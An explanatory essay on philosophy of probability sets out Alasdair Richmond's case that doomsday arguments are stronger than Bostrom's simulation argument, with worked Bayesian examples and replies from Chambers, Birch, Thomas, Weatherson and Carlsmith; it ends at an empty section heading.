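# Alasdair Richmond's case that doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments

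## The two arguments and Richmond's papers on them

Alasdair Richmond, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues that the doomsday argument is stronger than Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, though he holds that we can and should decline both. The doomsday argument uses our place in the order of human births to raise the probability that humanity will end soon. Bostrom's argument links expectations about future computing to the possibility that we live inside a computer program.

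Both arguments are examples of anthropic reasoning, the attempt to learn about the world from the fact that we are observers of a particular kind in a particular place and time. The physicist Brandon Carter presented the doomsday argument in a public lecture in 1983. The philosopher John Leslie, who had heard rumours of it, set it out in print in 1989 and became its most prolific defender, as Bostrom recounts in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003.

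Richmond makes his case in two papers in the journal *Ratio*. In *Doomsday, Bishop Ussher and Simulated Worlds* (2008), he defends the doomsday argument against a parody in which the same reasoning seems to support Bishop Ussher's recent date for the Creation, and then uses the parody against Bostrom. He ranks doomsday arguments above simulation arguments in *Why Doomsday Arguments Are Better Than Simulation Arguments* (2016), where he also sets a "doomsday lottery" against the idea that we are simulated people. That paper appeared online in March 2016 and in print in September 2017, so citations give either year. The University of Edinburgh's page on Richmond also lists a 2006 survey of work on the doomsday argument, and he wrote about both arguments for a wider public in *Apocalypse Now Does The Matrix* (2008). Another philosopher, Peter Lewis, ranks the simulation argument above the doomsday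 argument.

### From Leslie's urn to human births

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising credences when evidence arrives. For each hypothesis, you multiply your credence before the evidence (the prior) by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood), then divide by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses. The result is your new credence, the posterior.

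Leslie explained the doomsday argument with an urn, and Richmond retells the story with numbers. The urn holds slips of paper with names on them, yours among them. Either there are ten names or there are a thousand, and you start out fairly sure that there are a thousand: your priors are 0.05 for ten and 0.95 for a thousand. Someone draws the slips one by one without putting any back, and your name comes out third. If the urn holds ten names, the probability of your coming third was 1 in 10. If it holds a thousand, it was 1 in 1,000. So the posterior for ten names is

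(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.95) = 0.005 / 0.00595 ≈ 0.84

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. The odds for the small urn started at 1 to 19. Your draw was a hundred times more likely from the small urn than from the large one, so the odds became 100 to 19 in the small urn's favour. Any number from one to ten would have given the same probability of 0.84 as the three you drew, and any higher number would have ruled out the small urn.

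The doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to births instead of draws. Your birth rank is your position in the order of all human births, and Richmond puts it at around 60 billion for people now alive. If only a few more people will ever be born, our ranks are ordinary. If the eventual total is six trillion, we are among the first 1 per cent. Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001) compares an eventual total of 200 billion people with one of 200 trillion. Richmond repeats the example from a paper by the philosopher Bradley Monton. The priors are again 0.05 for the smaller total and 0.95 for the larger. The likelihood of having your particular birth rank is 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger. This ratio of a thousand changes the odds for the smaller total from 1 to 19 to 1,000 to 19, raising the credence in it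 from 0.05 to 0.98.

The smaller total still leaves 140 billion births to come. In his chapter, Bostrom considers a case where the population levels off at 12 billion and people live about 80 years. At the resulting 150 million births a year, the last birth would come in a little over nine centuries, so "soon" in this literature can mean a timescale of that length.

The figure of 0.98 depends on the prior of 0.05, so it is not a forecast. Someone whose prior for the smaller total is one in a thousand ends at about 0.5, and someone who starts at one in a hundred thousand ends at about 0.01, still confident of a long future. Leslie stressed that the argument supports only a shift in probability, and he hoped that people who accepted the shift would take more care over the dangers. Richmond likewise calls the argument a scaling factor, meaning that it adjusts credences you already have but cannot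 supply them.

The source of the priors therefore matters, and accounts of it differ. Richmond wrote in 2008 that the Carter–Leslie argument usually gets its priors from an indifference principle, which gives possibilities equal credence when your evidence favors none of them over the others. If humanity can number at most x people, each total up to x gets a prior of 1/x. According to Bostrom, Leslie takes his priors from a study of actual threats such as nuclear war and asteroid impacts. This second method suits Richmond better, because in 2016 he counts it as a merit of his own arguments against simulation that they need no indifference principle.

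### Who counts, and what existing tells you

Drawing from an urn is a random selection, but nobody picked you from a list of everyone who will ever live. To get a likelihood of 1 in 200 billion, the doomsday argument therefore needs a further premise, which Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. Bostrom presents this as a rule about credences, which does not require that anyone was actually selected at random. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Is Time Travel Possible*, Richmond professed "a lot of sympathy" with Carter and Leslie's general methods, but saw merit in the complaint that the notion of a random draw is hard to justify here.

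The reference class is the set of observers from which you reason as if you had been randomly selected. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) says that it could include every possible sentient being or only exact duplicates of you as you are now, and that philosophers have not agreed on one. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) treats this as the biggest problem with doomsday-type arguments, because the conclusion depends on the class and the choice of class looks arbitrary. Suppose that humans will one day give way to "posthumans" with vastly greater powers. If posthumans belong in your class, your low birth rank is evidence that few of them will ever exist. If they do not, it is evidence only that few more people like us will exist, and posthumans may still flourish indefinitely. Richmond claims that the reference classes in his 2016 arguments are more robust than Bostrom's, so the choice of class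 also matters to the comparison between the arguments.

Many critics of the doomsday argument reply with a second rule, the self-indication assumption (SIA), which treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Under SIA, you are a thousand times more likely to exist if there are 200 trillion people than if there are 200 billion. This exactly cancels the thousandfold factor from your birth rank, so the probability stays at 0.05.

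SIA has its own problem, which Bostrom illustrated with a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Cosmologists have two equally probable theories, one implying 200 billion observers and the other 200 trillion, and are about to run an experiment to decide between them. The philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because our existence already makes the second theory a thousand times more probable. Most people find this absurd. Richmond takes the story seriously enough to deny that SIA is an easy way to dispose of the doomsday argument.

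### Bostrom's three options

In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) starts the simulation argument with an assumption from the philosophy of mind, that a computer would be conscious if it ran a program that reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail. A simulated person is a conscious mind that a program produces, with experiences like ours. An ancestor-simulation is a simulation of a civilisation's own past, including its conscious people. Bostrom calls a civilisation posthuman once it has most of the technology that known physical laws allow. He estimates that one computer with the mass of a large planet could then simulate the entire mental history of humankind in a second, using less than a millionth of its capacity.

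How many of the people with experiences like ours would be simulated? Let p be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, N the average number of ancestor-simulations that each posthuman civilisation runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it gets that far. For every H people who live outside a simulation there are then pNH who live inside one. H cancels, and the simulated fraction is

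f = pN / (pN + 1)

Take p = 0.01 and N = 10,000. Ninety-nine civilisations in a hundred fail, and still pN is 100 and f is 100/101, or about 0.99. To bring f down to a half with the same N, p would have to fall to one in ten thousand. An average of 10,000 does not require much enthusiasm among posthumans either: it is what you get if one posthuman civilisation in a hundred takes an interest and runs a million simulations. Since Bostrom thinks that an interested civilisation could run far more than a million, he concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

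1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach a posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The derivation had a gap because H cancels only if civilisations that go on to run simulations have had, on average, about as many people beforehand as civilisations that never do. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, offered two repairs. They either assume that the two averages do not differ by an astronomical factor or count only people at our own stage of history. Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, found mistakes in both repairs and corrected them.

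So far the argument concerns fractions of people, and a further step takes it to what you should believe about yourself. Bostrom uses an indifference principle that he calls "bland":

Cr(SIM | f = x) = x

Here Cr stands for credence and SIM for the hypothesis that you are a simulated person. If you knew that a fraction x of all people with experiences like ours were simulated, and had no information about whether your own experiences were more or less likely than other people's to be simulated, your credence in SIM should be x. Bostrom gives the analogy of a DNA sequence with no visible effects. If 40 per cent of people carry it and you have never been tested, your credence that you carry it should be 0.4, however much you differ from the carriers in other ways. He restricts the principle to the question of which observer you are. It does not require equal credence in rival theories about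 the world, a requirement that leads to paradox in broader indifference principles.

Bostrom defends the three-way disjunction, though readers often wrongly credit him with claiming that we are simulated. In 2003 he recommended spreading credence roughly evenly over the three options, and in *The Simulation Argument* (2009), a reply to the philosopher Anthony Brueckner, he wrote that we are probably not simulated. Richmond reads him correctly, and his 2016 summary turns the disjunction into a conditional: people who think that advanced civilisations would run many conscious simulations should also think that they are probably simulated themselves. The two forms are nearly equivalent, because anyone who rejects the first two options is left with the third. To defeat the conditional, Richmond has to show that someone could expect a future full of simulated minds and still reasonably believe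 that they are not simulated.

### Two directions of inference

Richmond also claims that his arguments against simulation "abide better by the total evidence requirement", the rule that credences should rest on everything you know. Bostrom relies on a version of this rule when he defends SSA. In a large enough universe, somebody makes every possible observation, so the fact that someone has made a given observation could never count against any theory of such a universe. To test the theory, you have to use the more specific fact that *we* made the observation.

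Two of Bostrom's thought experiments from 2001 show how differently the doomsday and simulation arguments treat what we know. In one, you are one of a hundred prisoners, each in a separate cell. Ninety of the cells are painted blue on the outside and ten red, and you cannot see the outside of yours. Your credence that it is blue should be 0.9, the proportion of blue cells. In the other, a machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. On tails it stops, and on heads it creates 99 more people, in cells 2 to 100. You step out of your cell and find that it is number 1. This was certain if the coin fell tails and had a probability of 1 in 100 if it fell heads, so by Bayes' theorem your credence in tails rises from 0.5 to about 0.99.

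The simulation argument works like the painted cells. Bostrom supposes a ratio of simulated to unsimulated people and no evidence about which group you are in, then uses the ratio to set your credence that you are simulated. In the doomsday argument, as in the coin toss, you know your position and use it to revise another credence. Your birth rank is about 60 billion, and you revise your credence about how many people there will ever be.

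Bostrom thinks this favours his own argument. He considers it a much stronger and more controversial step to treat yourself as a random member of the whole human race, when you know which century you live in, than to be indifferent when you have no evidence either way. Richmond instead emphasises that birth rank is evidence, obtained by archaeology and radiocarbon dating. Without that evidence, he thinks the doomsday argument would be no more compelling than the parodies of it.

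## Why evidence about the past favours the doomsday argument

Richmond's 2008 paper begins with the philosopher Timothy Chambers's attack on the doomsday argument. Leslie's urn story supports the argument only if being born is enough like being drawn from an urn. In *Do Doomsday's Proponents Think We Were Born Yesterday?* (2001), Chambers argued that anyone who accepts this likeness must also accept an unwelcome parallel argument about the past. He called it the Ussherian Corollary, after Bishop Ussher, who dated the Creation to 4004 BC. According to the corollary, if our place in history is more probable when few people come after us, it is also more probable when few people came before us, so we should become more confident that humanity began recently.

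Suppose that six billion people are alive today, as Richmond assumed, and that nobody will be born after them. If 54 billion people lived before us, a randomly chosen human has a 1 in 10 chance of being alive today. If only 4 billion did, the chance is 6 in 10. By Bayes' theorem, being alive today should raise the odds of the smaller past population sixfold. Few people would revise their view of prehistory on such grounds, and Chambers concluded that we should not revise our view of the future on similar grounds.

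### Records of the past and none of the future

Richmond considers five replies and thinks that only one of them separates the two arguments. One reply is that somebody has to be unusual, just as somebody has to win a lottery, but anyone satisfied with that answer will not be moved by the doomsday argument either. Another is that the parody goes too far, since our position would be even more likely if the world had begun five minutes ago with everyone already in it. That only means that Ussher's date was too early. A third is that Ussher's chronology would also make doom more likely, because growth from two people to six billion in 6,000 years is so steep that our birth ranks would soon look unusually low. This makes the two arguments more closely connected. It also doesn't help to put our ancestors in a different reference class because minds like ours appeared only recently, which Richmond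 compares to supposing that everyone before us was a mindless zombie.

Richmond replies that we have records from which to estimate how many people lived before us, but no records of the people who will live after us. The doomsday argument starts from this estimate of the past. Anyone who puts our birth rank at 60 billion has already ruled out a past of 4 billion people, just as having your name drawn fiftieth from an urn would rule out the urn having held only ten names.

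Someone who allows a small chance that the records are wrong need not worry much either. The parody, like the doomsday argument, only multiplies the prior odds. If your prior for the short past is one in a million, a sixfold increase in the odds raises it to about six in a million. We have no evidence like excavations to make the prior for a short future that low.

Chambers suggested that cosmologists might one day rule out early extinction, which would make our evidence about the future comparable to our evidence about the past. Richmond takes him to be thinking of something like the Final Anthropic Principle, a speculation by the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler that intelligent information-processing, once it exists, will never die out. Even if that is true, intelligence could survive without us. We would need what Richmond calls "census-returns from the future" to match what we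 know about the past.

This is a good answer to the parody, but it does not address the premise Chambers attacked. Knowing how many people came before us gives no reason to think that being born is like being drawn from an urn. Richmond grants that the two arguments may have the same form, and that people equally ignorant of the past and the future might find them equally convincing.

### Hell in the Sun

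A determined Ussherian could answer that the records are misleading. The naturalist Philip Gosse argued in 1857 that a newly created Earth would have to carry false traces of a past, such as growth rings in the trees of Eden and a navel on Adam. No excavation could refute this claim. Richmond objects that if you may discard evidence to make your own position look likely, you can argue for almost anything.

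To illustrate this he borrows from Tobias Swinden, who argued in 1714 that Hell is in the Sun. Swinden reckoned that it would have to hold at least 100 billion souls. Richmond sets that number against the six billion people alive on Earth, treats the saved as negligible, and supposes that we are unsure which group we belong to. Counting heads then gives the probability that you are damned:

100 billion / (100 billion + 6 billion) ≈ 0.94

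With enough ingenuity, the hypothesis that we are in Hell can be made to fit everything we experience. Perhaps this does not feel like Hell because damnation is tolerable until you realise that you are damned, and perhaps that realisation comes slowly.

Richmond calls the reasoning self-frustrating. If you are in Hell, many of your beliefs about your surroundings are false, including your belief that people die and leave this world. Yet the calculation takes its figure for the living from censuses of the world you have supposedly mistaken for Earth. To reach 94 per cent, you have to keep your beliefs about how many people there are but give up your beliefs about where you are, which Richmond finds arbitrary. The Ussherian has the same problem, because he trusts that generations of scribes preserved a true history but believes that every physical trace of an older Earth is false. Richmond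 concludes that a hypothesis needs more in its favour than consistency with experience.

### A doomsday argument without birth ranks

If knowledge of the past protects the doomsday argument from parody, a version without it should be vulnerable to parody. Bradley Monton built such a version to defend the self-indication assumption (SIA). In Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher, nobody knows their birth rank, so nothing cancels the boost that SIA gives to the theory with more observers. Monton wanted to show that a doomsday argument could cancel this boost even in that case.

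Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, replaced birth rank with the property of being alone at 323 Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, during one minute of 9 April 2002. He stipulated that the hypotheses of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans imply the same number of people alive in that minute. Learning that somebody has the property then favours neither hypothesis. But if you reason as if you were a random member of the human race, *you* are a thousand times more likely to have it if the smaller total is correct, so your credence in that total rises exactly as it does with birth ranks.

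The philosopher Darren Bradley (2005) replied, in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, that Monton relies on birth ranks implicitly. Monton has to choose a property that somebody would have even if the smaller total were correct. Being the 500th President of the United States would not work, because a long future makes such a person more likely, so learning that there was one would favour the larger total. Once you know that you have a suitable property, you know that you are among the people whom both hypotheses include, and so you know roughly how early you were born.

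Richmond adds a dilemma that remains even if Monton finds a property without this defect. Two hypotheses can agree on how many people are alive now but differ on how many lived in the past. Your chance of being the person on Main Street is higher if fewer people lived in the past, so Monton's reasoning favours a recent beginning as readily as an early end. He could use archaeology to rule out a recent beginning, but then he would know his approximate birth rank. So he must either use birth ranks after all or accept Chambers's parody.

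Monton says his hypotheses should give the same present population because, if they differed, we could check them against population figures. But we cannot tell from a count of people now alive how many came before them, so this justification does not extend to the past. Monton could still accept the second half of the dilemma. A shift towards a short past looks absurd to us because we have records, but it might be quite reasonable for someone who knew nothing about the past.

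### Evidence from a world that may be simulated

Richmond also uses the parody against Bostrom, remarking that the head count in the Hell case involves probabilities similar to those in the simulation argument. The detailed objection that follows is reconstructed from his treatment of Hell.

Bostrom bases his estimates of future computing power on known physical laws. But if we are simulated, those are the laws of a simulation, and computers outside it might be far weaker than he estimates. His estimates would then be a poor guide to how many simulated people there are. Someone who concludes from those estimates that they are simulated keeps a belief about population sizes while giving up the beliefs about their surroundings that supported it. The past is also in doubt, because a simulation could have started last week with fossils already in the ground, just as Gosse thought the trees in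 Eden were created with rings.

The more faithful an ancestor-simulation is to its makers' past, the weaker this objection is against Bostrom. Physicists in a faithful simulation would find roughly the laws that hold outside, and their estimates of computing power would be roughly right, whereas being damned would not make Swinden's figures accurate.

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, argued that we have no reason to expect simulations to be faithful on this point. According to Birch, Bostrom needs us to have good evidence about the physical limits of computing to support his claim that posthumans could run so many simulations. He also needs us to have no evidence that we are physical human beings, because his indifference principle applies only when we have no evidence about whether we are simulated. Yet we seem to know at least as much about our own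 hands as about planet-sized computers. These claims cannot all be true, and Birch calls Bostrom's resulting position "selective scepticism".

One suggestion is that we could know more about computing than about our hands, because even if a computer we see is simulated, the machine that runs it must be at least as powerful. Birch answers that the simulators could instead give a single observer the experience of seeing a powerful computer, which would take much less computing than running one.

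He allows one exception, taken from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose you know that a brain in a vat somewhere has exactly your experiences. You and the brain have the same evidence about the world, so you can doubt which of the two you are without doubting what the world is like. This limited doubt is not self-frustrating in Richmond's sense. But it requires an exact duplicate of you, or at least simulated people whose evidence about computing is as good as unsimulated people's. Birch thinks exact duplicates are unlikely and sees no reason to assume that simulators would be honest about physics.

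Bostrom could instead give up the claim that our evidence about computing is certainly sound. He could argue that either we are simulated, or we are not and we can trust the evidence, in which case one of his three original options holds. Birch credits Bostrom with a version of this reply in 2008, and Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, still lists the question whether being in a simulation would undermine the argument.

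Birch denied that this reply would restore Bostrom's conclusion. In his version of Bostrom's DNA analogy, you hear that 60 per cent of people carry a certain sequence, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. All you know is that if you are not a carrier, the figure is 60 per cent. Birch saw no reason why your credence that you are a carrier should then be at least 0.6.

The statement "if I am unsimulated, a fraction x of people are simulated" is true in only two cases. Either the fraction is x, and Bostrom's principle sets your credence that you are simulated at x, or the fraction is something else and you are simulated, so your credence should be 1. Your overall credence is an average of x and 1, which is never less than x. When a reader made this point in an online discussion of the paper, Birch agreed that the reasoning was valid and that he had formulated the principle wrongly.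 But he replied that we also have to consider how likely we would be to have accurate evidence about computing, which he thought was much more likely if we are unsimulated.

Suppose there are 99 simulated people for each unsimulated one. Every unsimulated person has accurate evidence about this ratio, but only one in 99 simulated people does. Half of the people with accurate evidence are therefore simulated, so someone who knew they were in this group should have a credence of 0.5, not 0.99, that they are simulated. Birch's revised objection is sound to this extent, but a defender of Bostrom can respond by counting only people whose evidence about computing looks like ours. The disagreement is then about how many people in this smaller group would be simulated.

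### Thomas's expected ratio

In *Simulation Expectation* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas offers a way to argue about that number without relying on evidence that the conclusion would undermine. Thomas agrees that we lack good evidence for a high ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, because if we are simulated, we have little information about the world outside. Thomas therefore claims instead that *if I am unsimulated*, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is high. The expected ratio is the average of the possible ratios, weighted by their probabilities, and it counts only people who live on minor variants of 21st-century Earth.

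If you are unsimulated, your evidence about physics and computing is evidence about the real world. Our descendants may well never simulate the 21st century. But if Bostrom is right about computing power, they could easily do so an enormous number of times, perhaps on a whim. A small probability of an enormous ratio can make the expected ratio high even when the actual ratio is almost certainly zero.

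Thomas then needs a principle much like Bostrom's. If you know only that you belong to the group and that it contains r simulated people for every unsimulated one, the odds that you are simulated should be r to 1. From this Thomas proves that

odds that you are simulated ≥ expected ratio, supposing that you are unsimulated

An example from the paper shows why. Suppose that, if you are unsimulated, there is a 0.9 probability that nobody in the group is simulated and a 0.1 probability that there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. If your being unsimulated in a world with simulations gets a weight of 1, your being unsimulated in a world without them gets 9, because it is nine times as likely. Your being simulated gets 100, because in a world with simulations you are 100 times as likely to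 be simulated as unsimulated. The odds that you are simulated are therefore 100 to 10, a probability of about 0.91.

The last premise is that the rest of your evidence makes little difference. Your name and address, for instance, seem to have no bearing on whether you are simulated.

Thomas can answer the charge of self-frustration because he never relies on evidence about computing while also supposing that the evidence comes from a simulation. He supposes that you are unsimulated, finds that simulated people would then be numerous on average, and concludes that the supposition was probably false. The Solarian cannot argue this way so easily, because if you are alive on Earth, your evidence gives hardly any support to a Hell in the Sun but at least some to powerful computers.

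The parody still has some force. Someone who gives Swinden's Hell a probability of just 1 per cent, supposing that they are alive on Earth, gets an expected ratio of about 0.17 damned souls to each living person. If the damned had evidence like ours, the same reasoning would put the probability of being damned at 14 per cent or more. A probability of one in a million makes the result negligible, but not if the proposed Hell has a billion times as many souls. Thomas's argument is similarly sensitive to small probabilities of huge ratios, so we need evidence for those probabilities, not merely an inability to rule them out.

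A believer in the doomsday argument has a further reason to question the expected ratio. In the example, 0.1 was the probability of a world with simulations *supposing that you are unsimulated*. But you could instead start with 0.1 before considering whether you are simulated, and apply the self-sampling assumption to a reference class that includes simulated people. Only one person in 101 is unsimulated in the world with simulations, whereas everyone is unsimulated in the other world. Supposing that you are unsimulated therefore cuts the probability of the world with simulations to about 0.001. The doomsday argument uses the same kind of step to get from an early birth rank to an early end. The expected ratio falls from 10 to about 0.11, and your credence that you are simulated falls from 0.91 to about 0.1. Thomas's theorem holds either way. Thomas can reply that ordinary forecasts of computing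 already assume that we are unsimulated, so 0.1 is the right probability to use supposing that you are unsimulated.

The premise that the rest of our evidence matters little is also open to doubt. Richmond told Marshall that, on Bostrom's argument, evidence that simulating minds is getting easier supports the conclusion that we are simulated. Thomas disagrees. Suppose an unsimulated civilisation runs 100 simulated worlds, and each of those runs 100 more. Of the 10,101 worlds, the 10,000 at the bottom, or 99 per cent, run no simulations. If every world has the same population, the odds that you are simulated start at 10,100 to 1. If you discover that your own world runs simulations, the odds fall to 100 to 1, because you have learned that you are not in one of those 10,000.

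Thomas thinks the most interesting difficulty comes from a different piece of evidence, which is that we ordinarily say we know the universe is more than ten billion years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators would find it easier to build a small inhabited region and make the rest look real. If the group includes only people whose worlds really are old and vast, few simulated people belong to it, and the expected ratio drops. If it includes everyone whose world merely looks that way, we have left out evidence that we are unsimulated.

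This objection closely resembles Richmond's complaint against parodies that discard evidence, and Thomas answers it only tentatively. One answer is that our evidence may consist of how things appear, and the universe would look old and vast in a good simulation too. Another is that we may be unable to know that the universe is as it appears when the appearances themselves make it likely that we are simulated. Thomas admits to having no compelling argument for the second answer and considers a partial retreat. If we are unsimulated, our evidence may support high confidence that we are unsimulated, though it could still be reasonable for us to be less confident. An unsimulated person who set credences by total evidence, as Richmond recommends, would then be right to reject Thomas's conclusion.

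## The doomsday lottery and the case against being simulated

In 2016 Richmond went beyond defending people who believe they are unsimulated and argued that they are right. He began with an argument from posterior probabilities that he calls the "doomsday lottery", then suggested ways to reach the same conclusion from weaker assumptions. He claimed that his reasoning improves on Bostrom's because it uses more robust reference classes, needs no indifference principle, better respects the total evidence requirement, and has empirically plausible priors and likelihoods.

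Richmond's abstract mentions the doomsday lottery but doesn't explain how it works. The version below is a reconstruction based on the doomsday reasoning in his 2008 paper, and its numbers are invented.

### A lottery with 999 simulations

Suppose you give a prior of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses about the future. On H1, 200 billion people will ever live and nobody runs simulations. On H2, the same 200 billion people live outside simulations, but some of them run 999 ancestor-simulations of 200 billion people each, which makes 200 trillion people in all. Everyone holds a numbered lottery ticket, and yours is number 60 billion.

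If the tickets number everybody in a single sequence, with the unsimulated people first, your chance of holding ticket 60 billion is 1 in 200 billion on H1 and 1 in 200 trillion on H2. Learning that you hold it therefore raises the odds for H1 from even to 1,000 to 1, a credence of about 0.999. This argument against a future full of simulations depends on your knowing that your number is 60 billion. Every simulated person has a number above 200 billion, so you cannot know this unless you already know that you are unsimulated, and the lottery gives you no reason to believe that.

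Archaeology can only tell you your apparent rank. People in an ancestor-simulation also dig up bones and estimate that 60 billion people came before them. On H2, a thousand people therefore have an apparent rank of 60 billion: one outside the simulations and one in each of them. Your chance of being one of the thousand is 1,000 in 200 trillion, or 1 in 200 billion, exactly as on H1. Your credence in H1 stays at 0.5, and your credence that you are simulated is

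0.5 × 999/1,000 = 0.4995

(SIA would favour H2 from the start, because it has more people.)

A third option is to leave simulated people out of the reference class. This may be part of what Richmond means by a robust class, since we know that biological people exist but don't know that a program can be conscious. The probability of H1 again stays at 0.5, because both hypotheses include 200 billion biological people. But you cannot reason as a random member of this class if you doubt whether you belong to it.

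### Simulated people who know what they are

The lottery works better if many simulated people are unlike us. Franceschi (2016), in *The Simulation Argument and the Reference Class Problem*, argued that Bostrom arbitrarily considered only simulated people who do not know they are simulated. Posthumans might prefer to create people who do know, since it seems wrong to deceive billions of conscious minds. They might also save computing power with imperfect simulations, in which scientists would discover that they were simulated after perhaps ten years of research. If the simulated majority were like this, we could tell that we were not among them. Franceschi's third example is an immersion simulation, in which a person temporarily takes on a simulated personality. Such people would sometimes be simulations, in a sense, without being wrong about who they really are.

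This is a weak objection to Bostrom. His principle concerns people who have no evidence about whether they are simulated, so he has a reason to leave out those who know they are. Franceschi also concedes that if posthumans create both kinds of people, the worry returns if the number of unaware ones is very large.

For the lottery, however, people who know that they are simulated make a great difference. In a modified H2, only 9 of the 999 simulated populations resemble ours, and everyone in the other 990 knows that they are simulated. Ten people then have an apparent rank of 60 billion and no sign that they are in a simulation. If the reference class includes everyone, your chance of being one of those ten is 10 in 200 trillion, a hundredth of the 1 in 200 billion chance on H1. Your credence in H1 rises to about 0.99, and your credence that you are simulated falls to about 0.009. If the class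 excludes people who know that they are simulated, your credence in H1 stays at 0.5 and your credence that you are simulated is 0.45.

With the wide class, a doomsday lottery can count against your being simulated without assuming the answer. But the choice of class changes the result fiftyfold, and the evidence does not settle which class is right. In Bostrom's part of the calculation, the probability that you are simulated if H2 is true is 0.9 with either class, so on this reconstruction the choice is a bigger problem for Richmond than for Bostrom.

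### Weatherson's attack on indifference

Richmond's second claim, that he needs no indifference principle, matters most if Bostrom's principle is faulty. The philosopher Brian Weatherson argued that it is in *Are You a Sim?* (2003). He expects simulated people to outnumber unsimulated people eventually, but denies that we should therefore think we are probably simulated.

According to Weatherson, Bostrom's principle gets its appeal from the more general rule that if a fraction x of people like you have some property, your credence that you have it should be x. The rule fails when you know something relevant about yourself. Even if few people like spaghetti westerns, you can be confident that you do. Bostrom therefore restricts his principle to cases where you have no such information.

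Weatherson tests this restriction with an invented property. He imagines a perfectly rational person called Rat, who stubbed her toe last night while drinking vodka, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument. Rat is confident that nobody else has had exactly that experience. Weatherson defines a "suman" as either an unsimulated human who has had the experience or a simulated person who has not. Since almost nobody has had it, the fraction of people who are sumans is nearly the same as the fraction who are simulated.

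Suppose both fractions are about 0.9. Rat does not know whether she is simulated, so she does not know whether she is a suman. If she applies the rule to both properties, she gives each a credence of 0.9, and must give at least 0.8 to having both. But by definition a simulated suman has not had the experience, and Rat knows that she has.

The natural reply is that Rat's sore toe is relevant to whether she is a suman but not to whether she is simulated. Weatherson asks what reason we have to believe this. Even if we have no reason to think that an experience is more likely for humans than for simulated people, it doesn't follow that we have a reason to think it is equally likely for both. He adds that the two groups may not have the same evidence, since some philosophers think that seeing a dagger gives you evidence that you would lack if you only seemed to see one. He concludes that someone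 who knows that most people like them are simulated, but is still very confident of being human, need not be irrational, which is the position Richmond needs to defend.

According to the summary on his website, *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom replied that Weatherson had misinterpreted the principle and had not addressed the arguments for it. He repeated one of these arguments in a letter that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel published as *Bostrom's response to my discussion of the simulation argument* (2011). If you knew that everyone with your observations was simulated, you could deduce that you were too. So it is plausible that as the simulated fraction of these people rises through 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent, your credence that you are simulated should also approach 1.

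This is persuasive if simulated people can have the same evidence as you, but it need not convince someone who thinks that only unsimulated people really see daggers. On that view, an unsimulated person's evidence already rules out the case in which everyone with that evidence is simulated, so the series does not support Bostrom's conclusion.

It is also doubtful that a doomsday lottery can do without indifference. Richmond acknowledged in 2008 that the standard doomsday argument usually needs it for the priors. Even if he took his priors from actual threats instead, the likelihoods would still treat every birth rank as equally probable, just as the lottery above gives every ticket the same chance. Aranyosi, in *The doomsday simulation argument*, describes Bostrom's indifference principle as weaker than the doomsday argument's.

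### What your bookshelf tells you

The total evidence requirement seems to provide a quick objection to the simulation argument. *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, contains this objection. Even if posthumans create trillions of simulated people, perhaps none of them will have exactly your experiences. If nobody else has experiences indistinguishable from yours, the fraction of people with such experiences who are unsimulated may be 1, in which case you should be certain that you are unsimulated. For example, if future historians will have no record of which books were on your shelf, seeing those books might be enough to show that you are unsimulated.

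Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, his doctoral thesis at Oxford, defends a version of the simulation argument that survives this objection. He distinguishes two types. Type 1 arguments, including Bostrom's, rely on empirical claims about how much computing power advanced civilisations would have. They are open to Birch's charge of selective scepticism. Type 2 arguments do without these claims and have two premises:

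1. If you knew only that you had experiences of 21st-century Earth, and that most people with such experiences were simulated, you should think that you were probably simulated.
2. The rest of your evidence should not change this, as long as you continue to suppose that most such people are simulated.

To see why the bookshelf makes no difference, suppose there is one real 21st century and nine simulated ones. Before seeing anything, you would have no reason to think your particular set of books more likely to be in the real century than in any given simulation, so all ten places would be equally probable. Seeing the books does not favour one place over another, so your credence that you are unsimulated should be 0.1. Anyone who takes the quick way out assumes from the start that the books are in the real century, and then observes that the simulations do not contain them.

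This also gives Weatherson the reason he asked for. Rat's sore toe is irrelevant to whether she is simulated because it was no more likely to occur outside the simulations than in any one of them. Weatherson could still reject this judgement about priors, but he would have to explain why Rat's experience was more likely to belong to an unsimulated person.

Suppose that most people who seem to live early in their civilisation's history are simulated squid-people. Carlsmith accepts the strange consequence that you should give almost no credence to being an unsimulated human in such a world, even though you can see that you are not a squid. His reason is that another species might instead be simulating humans and misleading them into expecting a future of simulated squids. Richmond has a better case here that the simulation argument discards evidence, because you don't fit the description of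 the people who are supposed to be simulated. Carlsmith finds it hard to say how far Type 2 arguments extend.

### The evidence that doomsday arguments leave out

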